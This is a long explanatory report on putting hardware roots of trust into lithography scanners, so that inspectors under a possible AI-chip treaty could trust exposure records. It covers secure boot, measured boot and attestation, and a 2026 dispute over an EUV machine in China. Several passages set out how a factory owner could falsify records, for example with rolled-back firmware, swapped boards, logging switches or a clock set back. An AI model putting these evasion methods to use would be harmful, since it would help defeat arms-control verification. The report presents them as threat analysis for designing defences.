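# Hardware Roots of Trust in Lithography Scanners

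## What is a hardware root of trust, and why put one in a lithography scanner?

A hardware root of trust is a small piece of circuitry that a device's designers assume works correctly and that every other security check in the device depends on. Phones, laptops and AI chips contain one. A lithography scanner is the machine that prints the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. The idea of putting a root of trust in a scanner comes from arms control. If states ever agree to limit how many AI chips they make, each will want to know what the other's factories have printed, and scanners record data about what they print. Those data are useful only if the factory's owner could not have altered them first. Very little has been published on scanners in this role, so most of the evidence about the cryptography comes from other devices.

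### What a scanner does

A chip starts as a small area on a wafer, a disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern factories and has a light-sensitive coating. Inside the scanner, light carries the pattern of one layer of the chip from a mask (a plate bearing an enlarged copy of that layer) through lenses or mirrors, which shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. The light arrives as a narrow slit. The mask and wafer move in step until the slit has swept out a rectangle called a field, at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and then the wafer shifts and the scanner prints the next field. Other machines etch the pattern in and add new material, and the wafer comes back for its next layer, dozens of times. The exposure record lists which wafer and mask the scanner used, the dose of light, which fields it exposed, and when. A big AI processor takes up most of a field, so the number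 of fields in one layer is close to the number of chips.

The fineness of the pattern a scanner can print depends mainly on its light. By the usual rule, the narrowest line in a dense pattern is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres when k₁ is 0.3. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, usually with an NA of 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nanometres with the same k₁. A factory that has only DUV machines can still make finer features by splitting one layer over several masks and exposing the wafer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

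Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stress how narrow this part of the supply chain is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips using versions of a single process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV scanners. But they note that China's domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. China has no known EUV scanners, so an agreement that covered EUV but not DUV machines would leave a gap there.

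*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests counting a factory's scanners, or measuring its floor area, to bound the number of chips it could make. That bound may be very loose. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner handles 100 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year, which makes 800,000 wafer passes. If each wafer needs 20 passes and carries 60 large AI chips, that scanner could account for 40,000 wafers and 2.4 million chips a year, before losses to defects. But the same scanner can also print phone processors. If the factory declares that it made mostly those, inspectors cannot check the claim by counting machines, but they might be able to check it with a record of which masks were used on which wafers.

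### Hashes, signatures and start-up checks

Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips. It starts and controls the hardware, and it runs at a lower level than ordinary programs. Anyone who can change a scanner's firmware can in principle change what goes into the exposure record, so an inspector would need to know which firmware ran.

A hash is a short number, 256 bits long in one common version, that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Designers choose the calculation so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, which makes comparing hashes a practical substitute for comparing whole files.

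A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn the file's hash into a signature. The public key can be shared, and anyone who has it can check that the signature matches the file and the key. A valid signature shows that someone who had the private key signed this exact file. It does not show that the contents are true, since a scanner could also sign a false exposure record.

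The iPhone shows how these parts work together. The first code that runs when the phone starts sits in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. That code checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid, which it won't be if someone has altered the software. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system. This process is called secure boot, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone's security hardware as a highly reliable example. The first piece of code belongs to the root of trust because nothing checks it. It has to sit in hardware because an owner who can rewrite a program can also rewrite any check inside it.

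Secure boot alone does little for an outsider, who cannot see the check take place. In measured boot, each stage stores a hash of the next stage before running it, in a place that later software cannot overwrite. For attestation, the outsider sends the device a random number, and the device signs that number together with the stored hashes and sends everything back. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old response. The outsider then looks up the hashes in a list of approved firmware to identify what ran.

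All of this is commercially available today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the version in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, secure boot verifies the signed firmware, and the chip produces attestation reports for a separate processor to verify. In a scanner, a tamper-resistant secure module would hold the private key and sign both the attestations and the exposure records. This scanner design is an extrapolation from other devices.

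### The owner as the suspect

In most products, the root of trust protects the owner by keeping thieves and hackers from putting their software on the machine. Chip factories want this kind of security for their own equipment. SEMI, the trade association of the chip-equipment industry, writes that a factory needs practical evidence of which software is running on its tools, which accounts exist and which network ports are open, and that a supplier's declaration is not enough. A treaty inspector would probably ask for similar evidence, but the purpose would be to check the factory, which is the party under suspicion, rather than to reassure it.

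Some existing devices restrict what their owners can do with them. The iPhone stops its owner from installing unauthorised applications, and CNAS notes that many video games rely on a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. Wasil and colleagues point to a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect that the owner was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The opponents in these last two cases were gamers and miners. In an arms-control setting, the opponent would be the host, the company or state that physically holds the scanner, which may have the help of a national laboratory and can keep the machine for years.

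*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced states as the main adversary. For AI chips that attest to their own location, the main security issue it identifies is the private key, because an attacker who extracts it can make the chip appear to be anywhere. A stolen scanner key would be at least as useful, since the host could write and sign any exposure record. According to CNAS, commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

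Short of stealing the key, a dishonest host has roughly these options:

- Hide exposures. The host prints wafers and leaves them out of the record, by deleting entries or by restoring an older copy of the data.
- Understate them. Every job appears in the record, but with fewer fields than the scanner printed, or with a phone chip's mask named where an AI chip's mask was in the machine.
- Bypass the module. The host cuts it off from the parts of the scanner that do the work, feeds it plausible data, and runs the machine without it.

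A small falsification could be enough to hide a violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes, for a rough calculation of inspection costs, that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. With the round numbers used above, 10,000 chips require about 167 wafers, or some 33 hours of work on one scanner, and 100,000 chips require about two weeks. Defective chips would increase both times, as would the extra exposures that a DUV-only factory needs, but 33 hours is less than half a percent of one machine's year. A record accurate to within a few percent could therefore miss the smaller violation.

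Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material that show whether anyone has opened them. This standard seems right for the module in a scanner too, but it assumes that inspectors have access to the factory, because a broken seal is useful only if somebody comes to look at it.

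### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

A dispute between Washington and ASML gives some idea of what happens when there is no evidence that both sides can check. In June 2026, Hawkins and Leonard's Bloomberg article *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders of a concern that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Export controls have always kept ASML from shipping EUV machines there, and the company denied that China had one. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML had begun circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China".

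The document listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none in China. It said that ASML automatically detects when a machine stops, behaves oddly or loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without the company's help. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, are the size of a school bus and need constant servicing, so the company considers it close to impossible for anyone to move one unnoticed, let alone run it. The one EUV machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

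The officials were not satisfied. Several told Hawkins and Leonard, anonymously, that they had evidence of ASML shipping components to China, along with special equipment for transporting EUV machines. They would not show it or say whether they had evidence of a complete machine. ASML denied the shipments too, telling Reuters that it had never sent China any parts or equipment made specially for EUV machines. The Dutch trade minister said the government had taken no action over the allegations.

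On the public evidence, ASML had the stronger case. Its accusers offered none, and Gore-Langton notes that the US had aired similar suspicions before, also without proof. But the document could not settle the matter, because the count, the data link and the interpretation of the data all came from ASML, the company the officials were accusing of bad faith. Nobody outside ASML could use the document to check any of the 314 machines. The accusers gave ASML no serial number or address to rebut, so it was left trying to prove a negative.

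If each working scanner had contained a secure module, US officials could have sent 314 random numbers and received 314 signed replies, each with a firmware hash and some recent exposure records. (The press accounts mention no such module, so this is reasoning from how attestation works elsewhere.) The officials would have relied less on ASML's good faith, provided they trusted the modules and could independently check that each key belonged to a real scanner. A signature does not show where a scanner is, so they would also have needed inspectors on site or a method that measures how long signed replies take to reach servers at known places. Ansari rates the software version of that method as near-term for AI chips.

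Signed replies would have helped much less with the actual accusation. The 26 decommissioned machines would presumably have been switched off and unable to reply. Replies from known scanners cannot rule out a scanner that ASML never declared, or one that somebody assembled from parts and ran without its module. The officials' more specific charge concerned parts and transport equipment, which do not produce signed replies. A scanner that fails to reply may have been stolen, or it may be down for maintenance. Attestation helps to show that declared machines are behaving as declared, but finding undeclared ones still requires customs records, satellites and intelligence services.

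### What treaty proposals ask for at chip factories

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the same distinction and covers chip factories in more detail than most of the literature. It considers an agreement under which states report their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It describes three ways a state could make chips in secret: under-reporting what its declared machines produce, hiding extra machines inside a declared factory, or building a secret factory. To detect under-reporting, it proposes monitoring production with "in-line instrumentation" on the chip-making machines or their power supply, backed by checks on what materials the factory buys and what leaves it. It relies mainly on inspections, procurement data and satellites to detect hidden machines and factories.

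A secure module that signs a scanner's exposure records would be very close to the in-line instrumentation in the proposal. The proposal lists such instruments among measures that together appear able to catch an attempted violation at least 90 percent of the time. It does not say what they would measure or how they would withstand a host trying to fool them, so the estimate assumes that the hardest part can be built. It does describe how nuclear inspectors protect their own equipment with tamper-indicating devices, authenticated data and tests against calibration materials. Those methods could plausibly carry over to scanners, but nuclear inspectors install their equipment themselves, whereas a scanner's records begin in the host's computers.

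Other proposals focus on the factory rather than the scanner. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to visit chip factories, perhaps to stay there continuously, and to take sample chips from the line midway through production. The evasion method they list is concealed manufacturing capacity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) asks for inspections that could verify a cap on the number of chips or confirm that a factory makes only authorised designs, and for shutdowns that outsiders can confirm from satellite images and electricity use. It proposes restricting EUV machines but not collecting data from them.

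The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most demanding terms. It would require monitoring AI chips from fabrication onward, halt production at any facility where tracking was not feasible, and let the governing council cap yearly output so that no party could stockpile chips before withdrawing. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's consensus. The treaty lists EUV machines among the key inputs to monitor, but leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist.

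Ansari comes closest to an engineering survey, rating 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility. It covers roots of trust, secure boot and attestation, but in AI chips. It discusses lithography machines under export controls and supply chain control, as equipment to keep from the wrong buyers. The literature therefore describes roots of trust in some detail but mentions their use in scanners only in passing. None of these proposals gives a design for a root of trust in a scanner or identifies which of the scanner's computers it would attach to.

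## Which computers inside a scanner control and record an exposure?

A scanner divides the work of exposing a wafer among dozens of processors. One board measures the light, others track the positions of the wafer and the mask, and a central computer holds the factory's instructions. A useful exposure record must combine data from all of them, so the best place for a secure module depends on how those data travel.

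*Photolithography Control System* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) gives a general account of the computers that control and record an exposure. Zhang and Huang work at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and draw on published research, practical experience and what they learned from senior engineers in the industry. ASML and its university partners have published more detail on ASML's machines, much of it in student theses about motion control. These sources describe how scanners work but don't cover how someone might cheat with one, so any claim about what a dishonest host could do is inferred from the design.

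### One wafer's path through the machine

A robot, the wafer handler, puts the coated wafer on the wafer stage, the table that carries it through measurement and exposure. A similar robot loads the mask. These two subsystems should yield the identities of the wafer and the mask and the times they arrived. (Zhang and Huang describe what each subsystem does rather than what it logs, so most of the data named here follow from its function.)

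The alignment subsystem then measures where the wafer lies relative to the mask, which yields a set of position corrections. A wafer can go through as many as 30 exposures, and each new layer must line up precisely with the ones beneath it. Next, the focusing and levelling sensors map the height and tilt of the wafer's surface, because the image is sharp only within a very narrow range of heights.

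Some scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. ASML's TWINSCAN machines, which include both DUV and EUV models, work this way. Electromagnetic drives accelerate the two stages at up to 7 g, according to *Clearing the critical software path*, an interview from ESI, a Dutch research institute that works with ASML.

During an exposure, the wafer stage, the mask stage and a variable slit that shapes the light move together while the laser fires. A synchronisation subsystem triggers them. The stage controllers continuously output measured positions, and the dose control system measures the energy of each laser pulse and adjusts the light to keep the total dose right. Zhang and Huang's figures imply that a field receives roughly a hundred pulses or more, since a field takes dozens of milliseconds and the pulses come hundreds of microseconds apart. These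 pulse timings are for the excimer lasers in DUV scanners and do not apply to EUV scanners, which make their light differently.

An inspector counting fields would want data showing both that the stages made a scanning movement and that light arrived during it. Either alone could mislead, because a scanner can move its stages without light for a test or fire its laser for calibration. After the scan, the handler unloads the wafer, and the time of unloading completes the record for that pass.

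### The central computer and the boards below it

In Zhang and Huang's account, a central workstation coordinates the machine's subsystems for handling, stages, alignment, levelling, light and safety, each of which has at least one processor of its own. Three kinds of wiring connect the workstation and subsystems. Ethernet carries most of the data. Serial lines, an older and slower type of connection, are mainly for troubleshooting and loading firmware onto the subsystems. A separate synchronisation bus carries trigger signals from a master board to the boards that take part in a scan, because software messages would arrive too late and at too irregular intervals.

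The dose control board uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to collect signals in real time, and a DSP, a processor built for fast arithmetic, to run the dose algorithm. Elsewhere in the machine, SPARC processors running Solaris or Linux handle high-level control, x86 processors running Windows handle measurement and monitoring, PowerPC processors running a real-time operating system handle low-level control, and ARM processors do general low-level work. A dedicated industrial controller, isolated from everything else, monitors safety. The control software has more than 35 million lines of code.

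This variety makes a root of trust harder to build than in a phone. Each type of processor starts up in its own way, and an FPGA loads a description of a circuit rather than an ordinary program. An inspector who wanted to know everything that ran during an exposure would need evidence from every processor, or a good argument that the ones left out do not matter.

Zhang and Huang's account may not apply to scanners in general, because it closely resembles an older ASML machine. *Applying Software Product Line Engineering Techniques to Develop Simulators* (Nagy and Cleophas, 2011), a set of slides from ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology, gives the same figure of 35 million lines of code, running on a Sun computer and seven racks of PowerPC boards. Sun made SPARC workstations, and the first item in Zhang and Huang's reference list is a study of ASML's motion-control computers, so the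 two descriptions are probably not independent.

Scanners from any maker very likely have a supervising computer, real-time controllers below it, and hardware triggers for the scan, because nanometre accuracy at high speed more or less requires this division of labour. The processor types and the amount of code may be particular to ASML and may not apply to scanners from Nikon, Canon or the Chinese maker SMEE.

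ASML has also changed its hardware since 2011. *Performance Estimation of a Processor Module in the Real-Time Motion Control Platform* (Voskes, 2018), a master's thesis written at ASML, describes a main computer with an Intel Xeon processor and Linux. This computer runs the user interface, manages the software packages and computes schedules for the controllers. Racks of plug-in cards sit below it. Some cards hold single-core PowerPC processors that set up and supervise the rest. Others hold an eight-core PowerPC chip, the P4080, which runs without an ordinary operating system and calculates the stages' movements. Interface cards connect the racks to the sensors and motors.

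By 2023, a typical ASML machine had up to thirty computers exchanging messages, according to Roos in *Taking performance analysis to the system level*, an article written with ESI. The computers' clocks can drift apart, which makes it difficult to tell the order of events from different computers.

### Why signing has to wait

The table gives typical times from Zhang and Huang.

| Operation | Typical time |
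|---|---|
| Reading the energy of a laser pulse, from trigger to acquisition | about 10 microseconds |
| One cycle of a fast servo loop | 20 microseconds |
| Interval between laser pulses | hundreds of microseconds |
| One cycle of a general servo loop | 400 microseconds |
| Exposing one chip area | dozens of milliseconds |
| Changing the illumination mode | about 3 seconds |
| Exposing one wafer | dozens of seconds |
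| Exposing a batch of wafers | several minutes |

A servo loop repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the actual position with the intended one, and sends a correction to the motors. The most demanding loop in ASML's machines controls the wafer's fine positioning. Voskes reports a cycle time of 50 microseconds for this loop, somewhat longer than Zhang and Huang's typical figure. In each cycle, seven processor cores perform 333 small calculations, not counting the less urgent ones, and stop about 27 times on average to wait for data from one another. If a correction comes late, the wafer stage is in the wrong place and the exposure may fail.

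The control loop leaves little time for cryptography. An elliptic-curve signature, a common modern type, takes tens of microseconds on a fast server processor, and a small security chip can need tens of milliseconds or more. These are general figures, not measurements on a scanner. Signing the data in every cycle could take longer than the cycle. Even much smaller delays matter. Jambekar (2014), in *Performance improvement of motion-control applications using multi-ASIP in FPGA*, another thesis from ASML, considered moving part of the loop's calculations to a neighbouring card. Moving the time-critical part would have added about 1.6 microseconds, which Jambekar counted as a penalty. A keyed hash is much faster than a signature, but could still take about that long on an older processor.

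Nobody needs signatures at that speed. At the earlier round figures of 100 wafers an hour and 60 large chips per wafer, the scanner finishes a wafer every 36 seconds and a field every 0.6 seconds on average. Even a slow security chip could sign a record for each field. A signature can also cover far more than a short summary. In 36 seconds, a loop with a 50-microsecond cycle runs 720,000 times. Saving six 8-byte position values each time would produce about 35 megabytes per wafer, which an ordinary modern processor can hash in well under a second. The security chip would then sign only the hash.

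The scanner could copy data out of the fast loops without slowing them down. Each cycle Voskes describes has a less urgent part after the corrections are sent, and one of the eight cores does only scheduling, monitoring and background work. The loops can already include blocks that trace signals. Cryptography should therefore stay out of the fast loops, but it could work on copies of their data.

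ASML's experience with a different kind of logging suggests how long such an addition might take. Roos describes measurement code that ASML added to its software to find the causes of slowdowns. The code records when functions start and stop and which messages pass between components, about 200 million events an hour. The research project began in 2016, and the tool went into operation in May 2022, after engineers had reduced its effect on performance and were satisfied that customers would not notice it. Signed logging might take more or less time, but the precedent shows that ASML will add recording to production scanners when it has a reason to.

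But until the module signs the data, they sit in memory on the host's computers, where the host could change them.

### Where a false record could enter

Engineers load firmware over the serial lines, so a host with access to the cabinets could try to load its own. Altered firmware on the dose board could, for example, report fewer pulses than the laser fired. Each board could block altered firmware by checking a signature before accepting new code, but Zhang and Huang do not mention such a check.

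A host could also replace a whole board. Engineers swap boards when they fail, so a replacement would not look suspicious in itself. ASML's racks stand in a cabinet on the outside of the machine, and the motion-control cards are commercial products that follow an open industry standard. For a master's project, Voskes fitted a card from a different supplier into an ASML test rack and adapted the low-level software to run on it. Voskes had ASML's help and source code, and the card never became a fully working part of the control system. Still, a state laboratory could presumably get further, particularly if it had years to do it.

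Other changes require no new code. The control software reads many settings from configuration files and a dedicated database, because recompiling everything takes at least half an hour. These settings include machine constants (calibration values and other fixed numbers specific to the machine), hardware parameters, and switches that turn features on or off. If one of those switches controls logging, a host might be able to stop the record while running only genuine software. Zhang and Huang also list a "simulation-level setting". They do not explain it, but ASML runs its control software against simulators for testing. Nagy and Cleophas describe simulators that respond to the software's commands with realistic sensor readings and can imitate a lost or displaced wafer. Something similar could help a host invent exposures, or hide real ones behind invented data.

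Jambekar explains that the supervising card in an ASML rack loads parameters into the motion controllers at start-up and can send new ones while they run. Switching to a new set takes 50 cycles of 50 microseconds each, or about 2.5 milliseconds. So even a perfect check of the firmware at start-up would not establish which parameters were in force when a particular wafer was on the stage. The factory also has to write its own recipes, the sets of instructions for each product, in order to make chips, so an inspector cannot treat every change by the host as a sign of cheating.

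The exposure record seems most likely to be assembled on the workstation. An administrator who can write to its database could delete or change entries. This is probably the easiest of these attacks both to carry out and to prevent. A module that signed each wafer's record promptly and numbered the records in sequence would make later deletions visible. The module would not help against data that were already false when they arrived.

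The scanner sets its clock over the network using the Network Time Protocol, version 3, which keeps machines in the same factory, or even in different factories, on a common time. Zhang and Huang say that the scanner puts this time on its data, events and alarms. The host presumably runs the factory's time server, so it could set the scanner's clock back and make a secret night of production look like a duplicate of the previous day's. A secure module would need its own clock or at least a counter that only goes up.

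The exposure record remains vulnerable to tampering after it leaves the scanner. ASML sells software that runs outside the machine for calibration, diagnostics and automation, and factories collect data from their tools in their own systems. Signing the record inside the scanner would protect it as it passes through these systems. Signing it in the factory's database would be much simpler to arrange but would miss any earlier tampering.

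### What today's security rules cover

The chip industry has started to take the security of its machines seriously, but with a different opponent in mind. *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards* (Amano) describes how malware forced a major chip manufacturer to pause production in 2018. SEMI published two standards in early 2022 in response to attacks like this.

The first, E187, sets minimum requirements for factory equipment in four areas: operating systems, network security, protection of the individual computers, and security monitoring. The requirements include supported operating systems, secure transmission protocols, malware scans and access controls. The second, E188, is meant to stop malware from arriving with a new machine or a service engineer. It requires suppliers to scan equipment before shipment, and also covers later upgrades, repairs and the replacement of disks or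 computer parts. Both are voluntary, although a big customer can make them a condition of purchase. TSMC helped lead the work on E187.

E187 also covers only part of a scanner. *Introduction to SEMI E187*, a vendor's guide, says that the standard applies to computers running Windows or Linux. *SEMI E187*, by the industrial software company Kontron AIS, adds that it excludes industrial controllers and the communication of input and output devices. On that reading, the standard would cover ASML's main computer but not the dose board's FPGA or the P4080 processors, which run neither operating system. It applies to SEMI's equipment vendors when they develop and deliver new machines, so it largely excludes scanners already in factories.

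A third standard, E191, published in October 2024, comes closer to what an inspector would want. It specifies how each computer in a tool reports on its own security. According to SEMI, the first version covers the computer's identifier and its operating system's maker, name, version and build number. A version number is much weaker evidence than a signed hash of the software, since a modified system can report the original's number.

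The insider threat in the vendor's guide is a disloyal employee, not the management. A host that wanted to falsify its exposure records could comply fully with E187 and E188 and still have administrator access to the workstation. Compliance might even help the host a little by blocking the inspector's software as unauthorised code.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law, but its duty to report security flaws also does not stop a scanner's owner from exploiting them. The Act covers products with digital elements, and SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026) presents it as something chip equipment makers need to prepare for. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The Act plausibly covers a scanner sold to a factory in Europe. Its effect on scanners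 that ASML exports to Taiwan or South Korea is less clear, because the rules concern products on the EU market.

### The T4240 and its Trust Architecture

Some of the hardware for a stronger scheme may already have been inside ASML's scanners. The P4080, which Voskes reports in the motion controllers, belongs to a family of chips with security circuits that the manufacturer, Freescale (now part of NXP), calls the Trust Architecture. The T4240, which Voskes tested as a replacement, does too. ASML wanted to run its fastest loops twice as often, every 25 microseconds, and the P4080 was too slow. In Voskes's tests, the T4240 ran the same workload 2.4 to 4.5 times as fast, depending on how often its cores had to wait for one another.

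*An Overview on QorIQ Security Features Targeted to Secure the Embedded System* (Bost, 2015), a Freescale presentation, describes the security circuits. For secure boot, permanent fuses in the chip hold a hash of the equipment maker's public key. The maker can close the debugging port, which an attacker might otherwise use to read or change the memory. While the chip runs, another circuit repeatedly hashes up to four areas of memory and raises an alarm if anything has changed. The chip also has an input for tamper sensors, such as a switch on an access panel or a light detector inside the case. Depending on the settings, an alarm can block access to the secret keys, or wipe the memory and restart the chip.

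The T4240 has a newer version of these security features than the P4080. The maker can revoke a leaked signing key, and a counter that only goes up helps detect whether someone has restored old data. Part of the monitoring can run on a battery while the main power is off, which matters if the host can unplug the machine before opening it. NXP's *QorIQ T4240 Development System* confirms that the chip has secure boot, tamper detection and key revocation.

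None of this shows that any scanner used these features. Voskes studied speed, and tested the T4240 in a rack that imitated part of a scanner. The thesis does not show that the chip shipped in a scanner, and it recommends looking at other processor families because demand for this one was falling. The P4080 did ship, but Freescale's *Secure Boot For QorIQ Communications Processors* says the Trust Architecture is off by default. Each equipment maker decides whether to enable it, and ASML does not state its decision in any of these sources.

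If ASML turned the security feature on, it would have to choose how the scanner reacts to an alarm. A restart in the middle of an exposure could ruin the wafer, and SEMI warns that even a routine software patch can disrupt the timing of a production tool. A chip factory might well refuse a feature that stopped the scanner whenever a sensor misfired.

The protection also has physical limits. Freescale says the design prevents anyone from extracting secret values by any means "short of de-processing", which means taking the chip apart layer by layer. Most device makers can accept that exception, but chip manufacturers routinely take chips apart to find defects, so a host that owns a scanner is unusually likely to have the equipment and staff to do this. The Trust Architecture in a P4080 or T4240 would also cover only the motion controllers. The main computer above them has a different processor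 and would need its own root of trust before anyone could rely on the records it puts together.

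## How would the scanner prove which firmware it is running?

An inspector would rely on secure boot to block unapproved software and on measured boot to record what started, in order to find out what firmware a scanner is running. The steps below come from chips and standards for other equipment, although ASML's motion controllers do use one of those chips, the P4080.

### Secure boot on one board

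To prepare the scanner, the equipment maker, which for most advanced scanners would be ASML, creates a pair of keys, signs the firmware with the private key, and burns a hash of the public key into fuses inside the processor. A fuse is a tiny link that can't be restored once burned. Storing a hash saves space, since it takes 256 bits and the key typically takes 2,048 or more. Another fuse makes the checks compulsory.

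Freescale describes what happens when someone switches on such a board:

1. Reset circuits block all activity in the chip, including the debugging port, until they have read the fuses.
2. The processor runs its first code from a boot ROM, a memory inside the chip whose contents nobody can change.
3. The ROM code finds the loader, which is the next piece of software, in the board's flash memory, together with a signature and a public key. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses, which exposes a key that an attacker has substituted.
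4. It hashes the loader and checks the signature. If the check fails, the chip enters a fail state and does not start.
5. The loader sets up the memory and network connections, then checks the operating system's signature before starting it.
6. The operating system can check each application in the same way.

ASML's P4080 boards run without an ordinary operating system, so their loader would check the control program directly. Only the steps up to checking the loader's signature are fixed in the chip. Freescale supplies the loader as an example that equipment makers can modify, so the later checks happen only if ASML keeps them in. Anyone who obtained the private key could sign firmware that passes every check. The chip also cannot check what the code will do, and Freescale points out that "trusted" here means only authentic.

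A signature doesn't expire, so old firmware still passes the signature check. Suppose version 7 of a board's firmware has a flaw that lets someone alter the exposure record, and version 8 fixes it. The host could reinstall version 7 and use the flaw. A rollback counter, which can only go up, prevents this. The update to version 8 raises the counter to 8, and the start-up code then rejects any lower version.

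According to NXP's *Overview of Secure Embedded Processing in QorIQ Platforms* (2015), the T4240 has such a counter and the P4080 does not. To use it, the equipment maker has to supply a backup battery and write the comparison into the start-up code. The maker can instead revoke the key that signed the flawed version. The T4240 can hold up to four keys and revoke three of them, so the maker can do this three times in the life of the board. The P4080 cannot revoke keys, so if its signing key leaked, the only sure remedy would presumably be to replace the chip.

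### Measured boot and a three-file example

Several signed versions of the firmware may pass secure boot while the inspector accepts only the newest, so the inspector also needs to know which version started. On ordinary computers, a small security processor called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) provides this information. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the TPM specification, whose current version is TPM 2.0.

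The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) explains how a TPM keeps its record. Each stage of the start-up sends its hash of the next one to a register in the TPM. No software can write to this register directly. It can only extend it, by the rule

new value = H(old value || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The register goes back to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

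A toy example with two-digit hashes shows the effect. H takes the four-digit number formed by joining two values and returns the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, and the three files are a loader, an operating system and an application. In the altered case, the host has changed one line of the operating system, which changes its hash from 17 to 52.

| Component | Genuine hash | Register after it | Hash in altered case | Register after it |
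|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Operating system | 17 | 4117 → 43 | 52 | 4152 → 78 |
| Application | 68 | 4368 → 03 | 68 | 7868 → 11 |

The application is identical in both cases, but the final value is 11 instead of 03. The final value also depends on order, so if the genuine application ran before the genuine operating system, the register would end at 08.

A host could easily defeat the toy hash by also replacing the application with one whose hash was 60, which would bring the register back to 03. A real 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces the required one.

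The final value does not show which file changed, so the start-up software also logs every measurement. The log can stay in ordinary memory because, if the host edits an entry, the value the inspector recalculates from the log will not match the register.

The TPM cannot directly check what the processor is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that it depends on other components to send it the hashes. If the host could change the code that takes the first measurement, the altered code could send the expected hash and then run something else. The measuring code and everything it needs to work are therefore part of the root of trust. On many processors this includes low-level instructions inside the processor and the circuits that control the memory, so an inspector must often trust more than a few lines of ROM. When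 the TPM is a separate chip, the wires leading to it are another weak point because a host could try to send false hashes over them.

### What the inspector asks, and what the reply proves

RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is the standard description of remote attestation. It separates five roles that matter here, and a treaty could assign them to different parties.

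| Role | What it does | Who might fill it for a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The scanner |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and measuring hardware | ASML or the secure module's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies hashes of acceptable firmware | ASML |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | The inspector's technical staff |
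| Relying party | Acts on the result | The treaty's governing body |

The inspector sends the scanner a random number, and the scanner returns its log and a signature that covers the number and the register values. The signing key never leaves the TPM or secure module. The inspector checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares each log entry with the reference values.

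Without the random number, the host could save a reply from January, install its own firmware in February, and send the January reply whenever anyone asked. But the number shows only that the signature is recent, and the signed hashes may date from the last start-up. Birkholz and colleagues estimate the hashes' age by adding the device's reported time since measurement to the time since the random number was sent. If the inspector accepts measurements up to 24 hours old, those from a scanner that last started 90 days ago are too old, even if it replies in two minutes. The inspector also has to trust the reported 90 days, so the secure module would need a timer that the host cannot adjust.

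A scanner running unapproved firmware could also forward the random number to another scanner that runs approved firmware, and return that scanner's reply. Each scanner therefore needs its own key. The manufacturer can issue a certificate that ties the key to a serial number, but the inspector would still have to check at least once that the key belongs to the physical scanner.

RFC 9334 also allows signed timestamps, or numbers that a server broadcasts to many devices at regular intervals. Timestamps need a trustworthy clock. A host could delay the broadcasts on its own network, and the scanner might not detect this. Sending each scanner its own random number seems safer, and it seems practical because inspectors would have to check only a few hundred EUV scanners and perhaps thousands of DUV scanners.

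ASML and the factory may not want every treaty member to see the evidence, because a detailed list of firmware versions would help an attacker choose a target. In RFC 9334's passport model, the scanner sends its evidence to one verifier and receives a signed result that it can show to others. The members would learn that a scanner had passed but not which software it ran. However, they would all have to trust the same verifier.

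### Up to thirty computers and one reply

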